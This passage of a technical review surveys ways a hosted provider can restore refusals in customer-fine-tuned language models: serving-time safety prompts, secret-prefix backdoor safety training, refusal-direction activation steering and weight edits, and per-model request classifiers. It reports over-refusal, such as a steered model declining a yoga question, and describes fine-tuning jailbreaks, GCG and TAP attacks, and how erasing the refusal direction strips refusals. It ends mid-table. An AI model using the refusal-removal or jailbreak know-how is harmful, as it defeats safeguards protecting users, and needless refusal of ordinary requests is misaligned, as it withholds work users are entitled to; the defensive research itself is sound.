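The second set was closer to what a maths tutor might receive. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous. One asks how much beer a party needs, then for a post urging the guests to hold a drunk-driving competition. With the plain template, the untuned model answered 4% of these requests. After tuning, the model answered 22% when the plain template was used for both tuning and serving, 38% when the safety prompt was used for both, and 5% when the safety prompt was used only for serving.

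Lyu and colleagues also compared the safety prompt with the provider's other main tool, mixing refusals into the training data. They added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the maths data. Without a safety prompt at serving, this cut the rate from 11.00% to 0.25% on DirectHarm4, whose requests resemble the added ones, but only from 22% to 14% on the disguised requests. Adding the safety prompt at serving lowered the rate on disguised requests to 4%, about the same as the prompt achieved alone. The added examples helped mostly with similar requests, whereas the prompt applied to every request. But this was a single run, and all 100 disguised requests ended with much the same demand, so the evidence is thin.

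### A hidden prefix

Lyu and colleagues assumed a well-meaning owner and used no tuning data intended to remove refusals. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead assumed a customer who uploads harmful examples to a hosted service. They adapted the backdoor attack, the method behind the three nonsense words in the 2023 experiments, so that the trigger produced refusals instead of harmful answers.

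The provider first generates a secret prefix, a string of 150 random tokens that looks like gibberish. It then writes a handful of safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, and puts the prefix at the start of their system prompts. The customer's own records stay as they are. Training minimises

Σ over the customer's records of −log p(*a* | *s*, *u*) + Σ over the safety examples of −log p(*a* | *k*‖*s*, *u*)

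where *s*, *u* and *a* are the system prompt, user message and answer, *k* is the secret prefix, and ‖ means that one text follows directly on the other. The harmful records push the model to comply when *k* is absent, and the safety examples push it to refuse when *k* is present. Both sums fall if the model makes its refusals depend on the prefix. Once the model is in use, the provider puts *k* in front of every request, including harmless ones, without telling anyone.

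Wang and colleagues tested this with the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. They added 11 safety examples, one for each category of prohibited use, and ran the tuned models on 275 harmful requests:

| Model | Starting model | Tuned, no defence | 11 safety examples, no prefix | 11 safety examples with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
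| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

They count an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal expressions. The list includes "illegal" and "As an AI", so a harmful answer containing one of them would be counted as a refusal. GPT-4's ratings of the same answers, from 1 (harmless) to 5, support the Llama result: 1.22 with the defence and 1.11 for the starting model.

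Further tests showed that the prefix mattered both in the safety examples and at serving. Removing it at serving raised Llama's rate from 3.64% to 26.18%. Adding it at serving to a model whose safety examples had lacked it made almost no difference (33.09% against 34.91%), as expected of a meaningless string. Longer prefixes worked better, up to about 150 tokens. Replacing the random string with an ordinary English safety prompt of similar length gave 7.27%, so the model seems to learn to respond to gibberish more easily than to sensible instructions.

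The method also worked when the customer's file was closer to real business data. Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary dialogue-summary records. The tuned model's rate was 72.00% without a defence, 22.55% with plain safety examples and 10.55% with the prefix, while the summaries scored almost the same. Data screening can't help when a file contains no harmful examples, but 55 prefixed safety examples still lowered the rate from 6.55% to 0.73% for dialogue summaries and from 8.73% to 0.73% for database queries.

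The method requires the provider to control the training. It does nothing for a model already in use unless the provider tunes it again, so it is only partly a serving-time measure. Lyu and colleagues' rule relies on an association that the starting model already has, so a provider can apply it to an old model without tuning it again.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up on newer models in *Backdoor4Good*, building triggered refusals into Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B as one of four benign uses of backdoors. They describe the results as highly controllable and hard to tamper with. They prefer readable, open triggers, such as a marker for a "safety mode". Such triggers suit an auditor, but they are a bad idea in a hosted service, where a customer who can guess the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens for this reason.

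### Where the provider's text goes

In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model's owner wrote everything around the user's message. In a hosted service, the customer also writes a system prompt, so the provider has to decide how to combine it with the safety prompt.

The worst option is to make the safety prompt a default that the customer's own system prompt replaces. For example, the software for MosaicML's 2023 MPT chat models adds a default system prompt only if the user doesn't pass one. Most tuning customers write their own system prompt, so most would lose the protection, probably without noticing.

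Both research groups put the provider's text before the customer's system prompt. For ChatDoctor, the safety prompt came before the line that tells the model it is a doctor. Neither group reported results for the reverse order.

A third option is to place safety text both before and after the user's message. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a template called Self-Reminder, which tells the model to be responsible and repeats the reminder after the question. On the Llama model tuned with the plain template, it reduced harmful responses to 0.17%, compared with 1.08% for Meta's prompt, and maths accuracy was slightly higher (31.26% against 30.00%). Another advantage is that neither the customer nor the end user can write anything after the final reminder.

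### Copies of the prompt in the training data

The provider then has to keep its safety prompt out of training, starting with its own pipeline. Lyu and colleagues note that the official tuning code for public models usually uses the same template in training and serving, so an engineer who turns on the safety prompt for both would reproduce the 18.08% result.

Customers can do the same by accident. Meta's safety prompt is public and appears in its example code, and a conscientious customer might well paste it into every record. The check takes little compute, because even a large tuning file usually contains only a few distinct system prompts. The provider can compare each one with its own safety prompt, first word for word and then for similar meaning.

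The check on meaning is necessary because changing only the wording doesn't help much. The Llama model tuned with Meta's prompt and served with Self-Reminder had a harmful-response rate of 6.92%, compared with 0.17% for the model whose training data contained no safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues saw similar losses in safety with two other safety prompts, on both Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

If the check finds a match before training, the provider can remove the safety text from the training copy and tell the customer. If the model is already in use, a different kind of text may work better than another instruction. When Lyu and colleagues placed a sample harmful request and its refusal before the user's message for the same Llama model, the rate fell to 1.58% and maths accuracy was 32.17%. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it is the most promising for a tuned model whose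 customer had already used a safety prompt.

It is practically impossible for a user to reproduce a secret prefix by chance, so if its 150 random tokens turn up in an uploaded file, someone has leaked them. A provider could limit the damage by generating a new prefix for each job. Wang and colleagues tried five different random strings at every length and reported the average, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular string.

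### When the two sets of instructions conflict

The customer's system prompt may ask for something that the provider's safety prompt forbids. The best evidence on this comes from Wang and colleagues, whose harmful examples used a system prompt telling the model to "always execute users' instructions". Llama still refused almost as often as before tuning. They also tested the defence on the 2023 "absolutely obedient agent" data, where it cut harmful responses from 89.45% to 0.36% on Llama and from 48.72% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

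But in the main experiment, the safety examples carried the same system prompt as the customer's records, with the secret prefix in front, so training had already taught the model which to follow when the two conflicted. A model gets no such training when the provider adds a safety prompt only at serving. Lyu and colleagues' maths experiments had no customer system prompt that could conflict with the safety prompt, and the ChatDoctor system prompt asked only for medical answers. How well a prompt like Meta's would work against a customer system prompt that demands obedience is an open question, and I expect the result to be worse than 1.08%.

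A safety prompt can also conflict with what honest customers need. Meta's prompt forbids toxic content and asks for answers that are "socially unbiased and positive in nature", but a company's tuned model may have to quote insults to explain why it removed a comment. The prompt can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The untuned Llama model solved 20.32% of the maths problems without the prompt and 6.52% with it. Meta later stopped using the prompt by default, trading some safety for helpfulness. A provider would do better with a narrower prompt that only covers refusing harmful requests and leaves tone and style to the customer.

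Lyu and colleagues suggest that training models to prioritize system prompts over user messages might make safety prompts more effective. This would help when an end user's message conflicts with the provider's safety prompt. However, the provider and the customer both write in the system prompt, so the training would not resolve conflicts between their instructions unless the model also learned to tell them apart.

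## Steering activations toward refusal

A safety prompt has to compete with the customer's system prompt, but a provider that runs the model can also change the model's activations. For each token of a request, every layer outputs an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers, which the provider's software can modify before it reaches the next layer. Activation steering adds to this activation a vector that makes refusal more likely. Like a safety prompt, it needs no further training. The difficulty is making the model refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse harmless ones.

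### Finding the refusal direction

Most steering methods build on a recipe by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who tried it on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful requests from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, and ran them all through the model. For each request they recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's message, where the model is about to begin its answer. For layer *l* and token position *i*, the candidate direction is

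r(*l*, *i*) = (mean activation over the harmful requests) − (mean activation over the harmless requests)

Subtracting the means cancels what the two groups have in common, such as the template and ordinary grammar, and leaves what sets them apart.

The token position affects what the vector represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's message, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the template they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The recipe records at the template tokens, so its vector is closer to representing an upcoming refusal than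 a harmful request.

The recipe produces one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests that were not used to compute the means. They erased each candidate from the model's activations and looked for the one whose removal suppressed the most refusals of harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can use the same operation to strip a model of its refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses this procedure and lists its other conditions. Adding the candidate must induce refusals of harmless requests, erasing it must hardly change the model's predictions on harmless requests, and it may not come from the last fifth of the layers.

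At serving, the provider adds the chosen vector at its layer for every token:

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the original activation, h′ the steered one, r the refusal direction and λ the strength. Arditi and colleagues used λ = 1, which shifts the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. A provider can raise λ until the model refuses enough held-out harmful requests, then count how many harmless ones it also refuses.

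### Why constant steering refuses harmless requests

Steering toward refusal usually makes models refuse many harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector while their models answered 100 harmless requests, the models refused them. Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This happens because the added term λr does not depend on the activation h, so a question about yoga gets the same push as a question about bombs.

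In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both the gain and the damage from steering on three chat models that no customer had tuned. To measure the gain, they wrapped 100 harmful AdvBench questions in seven kinds of jailbreak (a technique for disguising or reframing a harmful request so that the model answers it) and counted how many the model resisted. To measure the damage, they used XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound alarming, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The table also includes CAST and AlphaSteer, which steer more selectively.

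| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest questions answered | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
| | Constant | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| | Constant | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1.0% |
| | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
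| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| | Constant | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79.0% |

Constant steering stopped almost every jailbreak but severely damaged the usefulness of all three models. Llama refused nearly all the harmless questions that sound alarming, though it kept most of its maths ability. Qwen still answered most of those questions but could no longer solve maths problems. A provider that tested Qwen only for false refusals on XSTest would have seen some of the damage but missed the more serious loss of maths ability.

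Steering can also reduce a model's factual accuracy. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three pretrained models to refuse, using three different methods, and then steered them. At strength 10, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions fell from about 30% to between 0% and 4%, regardless of training method. (Strengths are not comparable between papers, because the effect also depends on the length of the vector.) Gemma-2-9B's accuracy stayed stable throughout. They suggest that refusal and factual knowledge rely on some of the same mechanisms in Llama but not in Gemma.

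The choice of layer involved a similar trade-off in a third model, Qwen3-8B. Steering at the layers where harmful and harmless activations differed most cut jailbreak success by 28.2 points, compared with 10.8 points at the layers with the largest measured effect on refusal. But steering at the first set of layers also made Qwen's general-knowledge accuracy collapse. How well steering worked depended on the training method as well as the model, so a provider can't safely pick a layer and strength once and reuse them for every customer's tuned model.

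### Steering only some requests

To leave harmless requests alone, CAST (conditional activation steering) compares the request's activation at one layer with a stored pattern for harmful requests, and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. In the table, CAST barely affected XSTest results, but none of the three models solved any of the maths problems when using it. Sheng and colleagues think the condition misclassified the maths problems as malicious requests.

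*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) independently found the same failure. CAST's own search procedure picked layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B, which put many harmless maths questions on the wrong side of the threshold. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. Chhabra and colleagues found that CAST raised false refusals of ordinary Alpaca requests by 56 to 66 points on five tuned models. All three groups were comparing CAST with a method of their own, and more careful calibration might have done better. Still, a provider would face the same calibration problem with every customer, and making a maths tutor refuse maths is worse than the problem CAST is meant to prevent.

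Kwon and colleagues also tested two other conditional methods: AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength from request to request, and SafeSwitch, which monitors the model's internal state with a small trained probe. AdaSteer left Llama's maths score almost intact (71.8%) but cut Qwen's to 7.4%. SafeSwitch preserved both models' maths performance but reduced the share of XSTest questions that Qwen answered from 96.8% to 74.4%.

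AltSteer's own condition averages the cosine similarity between the request's activation and the refusal vector over all layers, and steers only if the average is above zero. On Llama, 95.9% of the requests that triggered steering were harmful, and maths accuracy barely changed (74.3%), but 23.5% of harmful requests didn't trigger it. AltSteer also has a different aim, to make refusals more helpful by adding a safe alternative. It did not make Llama refuse more often on any of the four sets of harmful requests, so its results show that conditional steering can spare harmless requests, but not that it can restore lost refusals.

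This condition triggers steering when the model already leans toward refusing, so on a tuned model it may miss the requests that most need steering, those where tuning has weakened that lean. A condition that detects harmfulness instead might hold up better. Zhao and colleagues tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples until the models accepted harmful requests not seen in training, and the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message barely changed. They report a similar result for the refusal signal, so the concern about the refusal-based condition may be overstated. However, Kwon and colleagues found that a harmfulness condition of this kind missed many adversarial requests.

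The refusal direction seems more reliable for steering than the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse up to 100% of harmless requests by steering along the refusal direction and up to 94% by steering along the harmfulness direction, but the harmfulness direction worked much less well on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector r with a vector computed from the activation itself:

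h′ = h + λΔh

where Δ is a matrix that the provider computes in advance for each steered layer. Δh should be close to zero for harmless requests and close to r for harmful ones. The computation has three steps.

1. Run many harmless requests through the model and collect their activations at the last token as the columns of a matrix H_b. The requirement that steering leave them alone is ΔH_b = 0. In the language of linear algebra, every row of Δ must lie in the null space of H_b, the set of vectors perpendicular to all the harmless activations.
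2. Find the directions that harmless activations hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues. Put them side by side in a matrix Û and form P = ÛÛᵀ, which keeps the part of any activation that lies along those directions and discards the rest. Then write Δ as Δ̃P. Whatever Δ̃ is, harmless activations now come out close to zero.
3. Choose Δ̃ by least squares so that Δ̃PH_m is as close as possible to R, with a penalty on large values. H_m holds the activations of harmful requests, and every column of R is the refusal vector r. This problem has an exact solution in closed form, so no gradient training is necessary.

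Harmless activations spread at least a little in nearly every direction, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest few per cent as zero. Treating a larger share as zero gives the method more directions for recognising harmful requests, but it also steers harmless ones more.

On all three models, AlphaSteer stayed within about three points of the unsteered model's scores on XSTest and maths, and resisted more than 90% of jailbreaks on average. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of harmful requests written in a cipher. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how it performs on larger models or reasoning models, and their main tests did not include any customer-tuned model.

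The constraint protects only the kinds of harmless request that went into H_b. The customer's training file is an unusually good source of these for a hosted provider, because it contains the sort of request the customer's product will receive. The provider would need to screen the file first, though, because the constraint would also stop the steering from acting on any harmful requests in it.

### Writing the correction into the weights

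Adding vectors at run time requires changing the serving software and slows the model somewhat. Chhabra and colleagues avoid this with SPECTRA (Spectral Refusal Alignment), which edits the tuned model's weights once. They also tested it on models that had undergone ordinary domain tuning, so it is the steering work closest to the problem a hosted service faces.

The edit applies to a matrix W whose output feeds into the activations of one layer, either the output projection of the attention block or that of the feed-forward block (MLP). First, the provider runs harmful requests through the tuned model and records the inputs to W as the columns of a matrix X. A singular value decomposition of WX gives the directions in which W's output is largest on harmful requests. The provider keeps the top ρ of them as the columns of U and forms Π = UUᵀ, which discards the part of an output that lies outside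 these directions. The new matrix is

W′ = W + α r₁ r₁ᵀ Π W

where r₁ is the starting model's refusal direction and α is a positive number that sets the strength.

Chhabra and colleagues prove that this edit is equivalent to activation steering. Let x be any input to the matrix and h = Wx its output before the edit. Then

h′ = W′x = Wx + α r₁ r₁ᵀ Π W x = h + β r₁, with β = α r₁ᵀ Π h

The scalar r₁ᵀΠh measures how far h already points along the refusal direction, counting only the part of h that Π keeps. Multiplying it by α gives β, the amount of the refusal direction that the edit adds for this token. In constant steering, that amount is always λ.

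As a two-dimensional example, let r₁ = (0.6, 0.8), let Π keep the first coordinate and set the second to zero, and let α = 0.5.

| Output before the edit, h | Πh | r₁ᵀΠh | β | Output after the edit, h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | (5.9, 1.2) |
| (0, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 5) |
| (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) | −3 | −1.5 | (−5.9, −1.2) |

In the first row, h points partly toward refusal, and the edit pushes it further in that direction. In the second, h also points partly toward refusal, but along a coordinate that Π discards, so the edit doesn't change h. In the third, h points away from refusal, and the edit pushes it further away.

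Chhabra and colleagues emphasise that harmless requests should give a β near zero, so the edit would leave them alone without any threshold. The formula also implies a limitation, though this is an inference here and not one of their findings. Because β is proportional to the refusal signal already in h, the edit can amplify whatever signal remains after tuning but cannot create one. If tuning had erased the signal for a harmful request, the edit would do nothing, and if tuning had reversed it, the edit would make the model more compliant. Constant steering is cruder, but it adds the same amount however little signal is left.

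The added term is a single column, r₁, multiplied by a single row, α r₁ᵀΠW. A LoRA adapter is also a product of two thin matrices, so a provider that serves many customers from one shared copy of the starting model could store the edit as one more column and row in each customer's adapter, without changing the shared weights. The effect of α depends on the length of r₁. The experiments used values of α between 0.01 and 0.1. If r₁ had length one, as in the example, an α of 0.01 would strengthen the refusal signal by at most 1%, which could hardly produce the effects that Chhabra and colleagues measured. Presumably they kept the vector at its original, much greater length.

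### The starting model's direction or the tuned model's own

A provider can compute a refusal direction from the starting model (r₁) or from the tuned model (r₂). One reason to use r₂ is that it comes from the model being steered. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two on a version of Llama-2-7b-chat tuned on medical data. Tuning moved the layer where the selection procedure finds the best direction from 14 to 13, so they tried both layers. They used the edit without Π, which is equivalent to letting Π keep everything. Their main measure was the success rate of GCG's optimised attack strings.

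| Direction | Layer | GCG success | Harmful answers to blunt requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 31% | 0% |
| r₁ (starting model) | 13 | 4% | 0% |
| r₁ (starting model) | 14 | 20% | 1% |
| r₂ (tuned model) | 13 | 25% | 0% |
| r₂ (tuned model) | 14 | 27% | 1% |
| r₂ − r₁ | 13 | 4% | 3% |
| r₂ − r₁ | 14 | 18% | 1% |

The starting model's direction, applied at the tuned model's layer, worked best. The difference r₂ − r₁ worked as well against GCG attacks, but it made the model worse on blunt requests and against attacks that manipulate how it samples words. With Π restored and other values of α, GCG attacks succeeded 6% of the time.

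To find out why r₁ worked better, Chhabra and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests through the starting model and the tuned one. Tuning had weakened both directions about equally. On harmful requests, layer 13 wrote roughly a quarter less of each into the activations, and almost all of that drop came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than changes in the layer's own weights. About three quarters of the signal remained for the edit to amplify, which is consistent with the edit working here.

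The edit was more selective along r₁ than along r₂. At the last token before the answer begins, it added much more along r₁ for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The two amounts were closer together along r₂.

The two vectors differ in token position as well as in the model they came from, because the selection procedure took r₁ from the last token of the template and r₂ from the fifth-last. Given what Zhao and colleagues found about the last token, position might explain part of the advantage. Testing a direction taken from the tuned model at the last token would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison of GCG success did not include one, and it covered only one tuned model.

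Whatever the answer to this question, r₁ is convenient for a provider because it is the same for every customer who tunes the same starting model, so the provider can compute it once. The selected layer, however, can change with tuning. In Gemma-2-9B, medical tuning moved it from 31 to 21, while finance tuning left it at 31. The provider therefore still has to run the selection procedure on each tuned model to find the layer, even though it discards the resulting vector.

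### Results on five tuned models

Chhabra and colleagues applied the full method to five public models, each tuned on data from medicine, law or finance. They ran GCG against the edited models, so the attack could adapt to the edit. TAP is an automated attack that works without access to the weights. Each cell shows the rate of harmful answers before and after the edit. The last column covers harmful requests from the model's own field, such as medical requests for a medical model.

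| Tuned model | Blunt requests | GCG | TAP | Requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 22% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 58% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 28% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 8% → 10% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

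The gains on Gemma are large. The Gemma finance model had lost more of its refusals than any other model, and the edit restored them almost everywhere. On the Llama finance model, the edit did little except against TAP. GCG still succeeded 47% of the time, and the success rates of two other attacks did not change.

Four of the five models already refused nearly every blunt request before the edit, so the table mostly measures resistance to attacks rather than the everyday loss of refusals. The results also omit the starting models' rates under the same attacks, so it is impossible to tell how much of each gain repaired damage from tuning and how much made the model more resistant than it was originally. Chhabra and colleagues tuned α and ρ separately for each model, and their published sweep of α used GCG success, the same measure reported in the results, so the figures may slightly overstate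 the method's benefit.

On 1,000 harmless Alpaca requests, SPECTRA raised the false-refusal rate by 0.2 points on average. The largest increase was 1.3 points, for the Gemma finance model. Constant steering raised the rate by 94.0 points on the same models. Scores on the customers' own subjects hardly changed, though the Gemma finance model lost five points on a general reading test.

Alpaca is an easy test, however, because its requests are mostly bland and the harmless examples used to compute the direction came from the same collection. A moderation tool or a medical assistant receives harmless requests that sound much more harmful. The restriction to harmful directions is also looser than the paper's term "low-rank" suggests. For the Llama models, Π kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions, so it can't exclude most harmless activity by itself. The selectivity must come largely from r₁,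 so it is more important to test the edit on sensitive but legitimate requests.

### Models that have lost most of their refusals

Harmless domain tuning leaves much of the refusal signal in place. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested steering on five models that had been deliberately made compliant, which are closer to what a hostile customer would want. Three were chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from which they had first erased the refusal direction. The other two were versions of Llama-3.1-8B that members of the public had tuned to answer anything.

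The usual way to select a refusal direction is to check the model's output for refusal phrases, which doesn't work if the model has stopped refusing. COSMIC selects a direction from activations alone. It picks the candidate that, when added, makes the activations of harmless requests most similar to those of harmful ones and, when erased, makes the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones.

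Siu and colleagues then steered with a formula that does not depend on how much refusal signal remains. It replaces the activation's component along the refusal direction with the average for harmless requests, then adds the direction at strength α. At α = 1, this lowered harmful-response rates by 10–20% (presumably percentage points), with a minor effect on false refusals. The reduction is useful, but a deliberately uncensored model remains far from safe.

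Raising the steering strength did not reliably make models safer. At strengths 2 and 3, Gemma-2-9B answered more harmful requests than it did without steering. One of the two publicly tuned Llama models became safer at strength 1 but returned to roughly its unsteered behaviour at strength 2. Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal in such models may not lie along a simple line, or that the difference in means fails to capture the right one. A provider therefore cannot rely on higher strength to fix a weak result and has to measure each setting it might use.

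They took their directions from the weakened models. A hosted provider also has the starting model, whose direction worked much better on the medical Llama. Neither group tried a starting model's direction on a deliberately uncensored model, and that experiment would be more useful to a hosted service than another test on harmless data.

The other large gap in the evidence is model size. Nearly all of these results come from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the tested models that resemble an honest customer's had only harmless domain tuning. Siu and colleagues steered some larger models, but without any further fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, erasing the refusal direction removed refusals very effectively, but adding it produced fewer refusals than it did in smaller models. If that holds for the still larger models that commercial services offer, steering will be better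 at removing their refusals than at restoring them.

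## Adding a request classifier built for each tuned model

A provider can also leave the tuned model's behaviour alone and use a request classifier to control which requests reach it. Llama Guard and similar classifiers use one network for every model. HyperSafe, a method from July 2026, makes a small classifier for each tuned model without running any training on that model.

### How HyperSafe makes a classifier

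HyperSafe's classifier is a small side network that runs next to the tuned model, takes its activations as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Normally the provider would have to train one for every customer. HyperSafe instead trains a hypernetwork, a second network that predicts the weights such training would have produced.

The provider does the heavy computation once for each starting model. HyperSafe tuned the starting model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each result. The harmful training examples were about 7,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of provocative questions, and the harmless ones came from the dataset used to tune that model. The hypernetwork then learned to map each tuned model to its side network. Its training penalised differences between the generated and trained weights, as well as wrong scores from the generated side network on probe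 prompts.

After that, each new tuned model needs three steps.

1. Run 50 calibration prompts x₁, …, x₅₀ from the customer's own field through the tuned model and average the activations at each layer *l*, so that f(*l*) = (1/50) Σ h(*l*, xᵢ). Together these averages form a fingerprint of the model.
2. Pass the fingerprint through the hypernetwork once. Its output is the complete set of weights for the side network.
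3. Run the side network on every request. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the request goes to a refusal. Otherwise the tuned model answers exactly as it would have done without the side network.

The tuned model's weights never change, and the provider needs no harmful examples at this stage. The calibration prompts could presumably come from the customer's training file. With too few of them, the classifier blocks harmless requests. The Llama model tuned on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) scored 82.3% on its task with 10 prompts and 86.9% with 50. Using more than 50 brought almost no gain.

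### Results on twelve unfamiliar tasks

The developers tested HyperSafe on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with 22 public datasets, including school mathematics, news classification and general instructions. In each of three splits, the hypernetwork trained on 18 datasets and then produced side networks for models tuned on the other four, which gave 12 held-out tasks per starting model. The table shows average harmful-response rates over those 12 tasks. HEx-PHI is the set of requests that Qi and colleagues built for their 2023 experiments.

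| Starting model | Test requests | Starting model alone | Tuned | Tuned, with HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| | HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| | HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

The highest rate for any single tuned model was 0.7%. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen.

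Two Llama models lost considerably more than the average. Accuracy on AG News, the news classification task, fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and the score on Dolly's general instructions fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. Since a request that passes the classifier gets the tuned model's usual answer, a real loss can only come from harmless requests that the classifier blocked. If those requests were otherwise typical and scored zero, the classifier blocked about 4% of the AG News test and 9% of the Dolly test. Refusing one ordinary instruction in eleven would be a serious fault in a general assistant. (One of the maths scores rose by 0.3 points with HyperSafe, which blocking cannot cause, so differences of that size are probably noise.)

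The results also depend on the hypernetwork's training data. When the developers left out all the general-instruction datasets, the average harmful-response rate on four held-out Llama tasks rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Leaving out mathematics and code, or dialogue, made almost no difference. A provider would therefore have to train the hypernetwork on tuned models that cover the kinds of work its customers do, and check the results again when new kinds of customer arrive.

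### Compared with retraining on one example

HyperSafe's developers compared it with a method that changes the tuned model itself, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety at One Shot*. The provider trains the tuned model for 10 more epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the method's effect to the training updates, because the update from one general refusal points in nearly the same few directions as the average update from a large set of refusals, and roughly opposite to the updates from harmful examples.

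In the paper's own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut the harmful-response rate after tuning on database queries from 18.5% to 0.0%, and task performance stayed at 98.3%. It did equally well after tuning on school mathematics and dialogue summaries. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it brought the rate back to roughly the starting model's level or below, and task performance fell by at most 0.3 points.

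On HyperSafe's tasks, the same method did severe damage to some models. These are the task scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Tuned | With HyperSafe | After one-example retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 86.6 | 86.5 | 18.8 |
| OpenHermes (instructions) | 54.9 | 54.6 | 16.4 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 39.0 | 38.9 | 15.2 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 37.8 | 34.4 | 16.9 |
| AG News (classification) | 94.1 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
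| BoolQ (reading questions) | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 54.0 |

The 18.8% score on ARC, a multiple-choice test, is lower than guessing among four options would give, so the retrained model was probably refusing the questions or answering in the wrong format. On Qwen2, the method preserved the ARC score but cut the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, from 93.2% to 58.0%. It also left more harmful responses on Qwen2 than HyperSafe did, and its average on HEx-PHI was 6.6%.

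The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because the 12 held-out tasks include none of the three that Zhang and colleagues used, and the models differ slightly. HyperSafe's developers also ran the rival method and may not have found its best settings. Zhang and colleagues report that adding more safety examples noticeably reduces task performance, and the right amount of retraining may vary from customer to customer. A provider that used the method would have to test each retrained model on the customer's own task before releasing it.

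The evidence for one-example retraining is clearly stronger when the tuning data is harmful. When Zhang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into the database queries, the Llama model answered 96.7% of harmful requests, and one-example retraining reduced this to 0.0%. It worked even when the customer's data paired the question used for the repair with a harmful answer.

### Compared with Llama Guard 4

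Llama Guard 4 is Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. It reads the text of a request or an answer and doesn't look inside the model it protects, so one copy can serve every customer. HyperSafe's developers report these figures for the Llama 3 models:

| Test requests | Llama Guard 4 | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|
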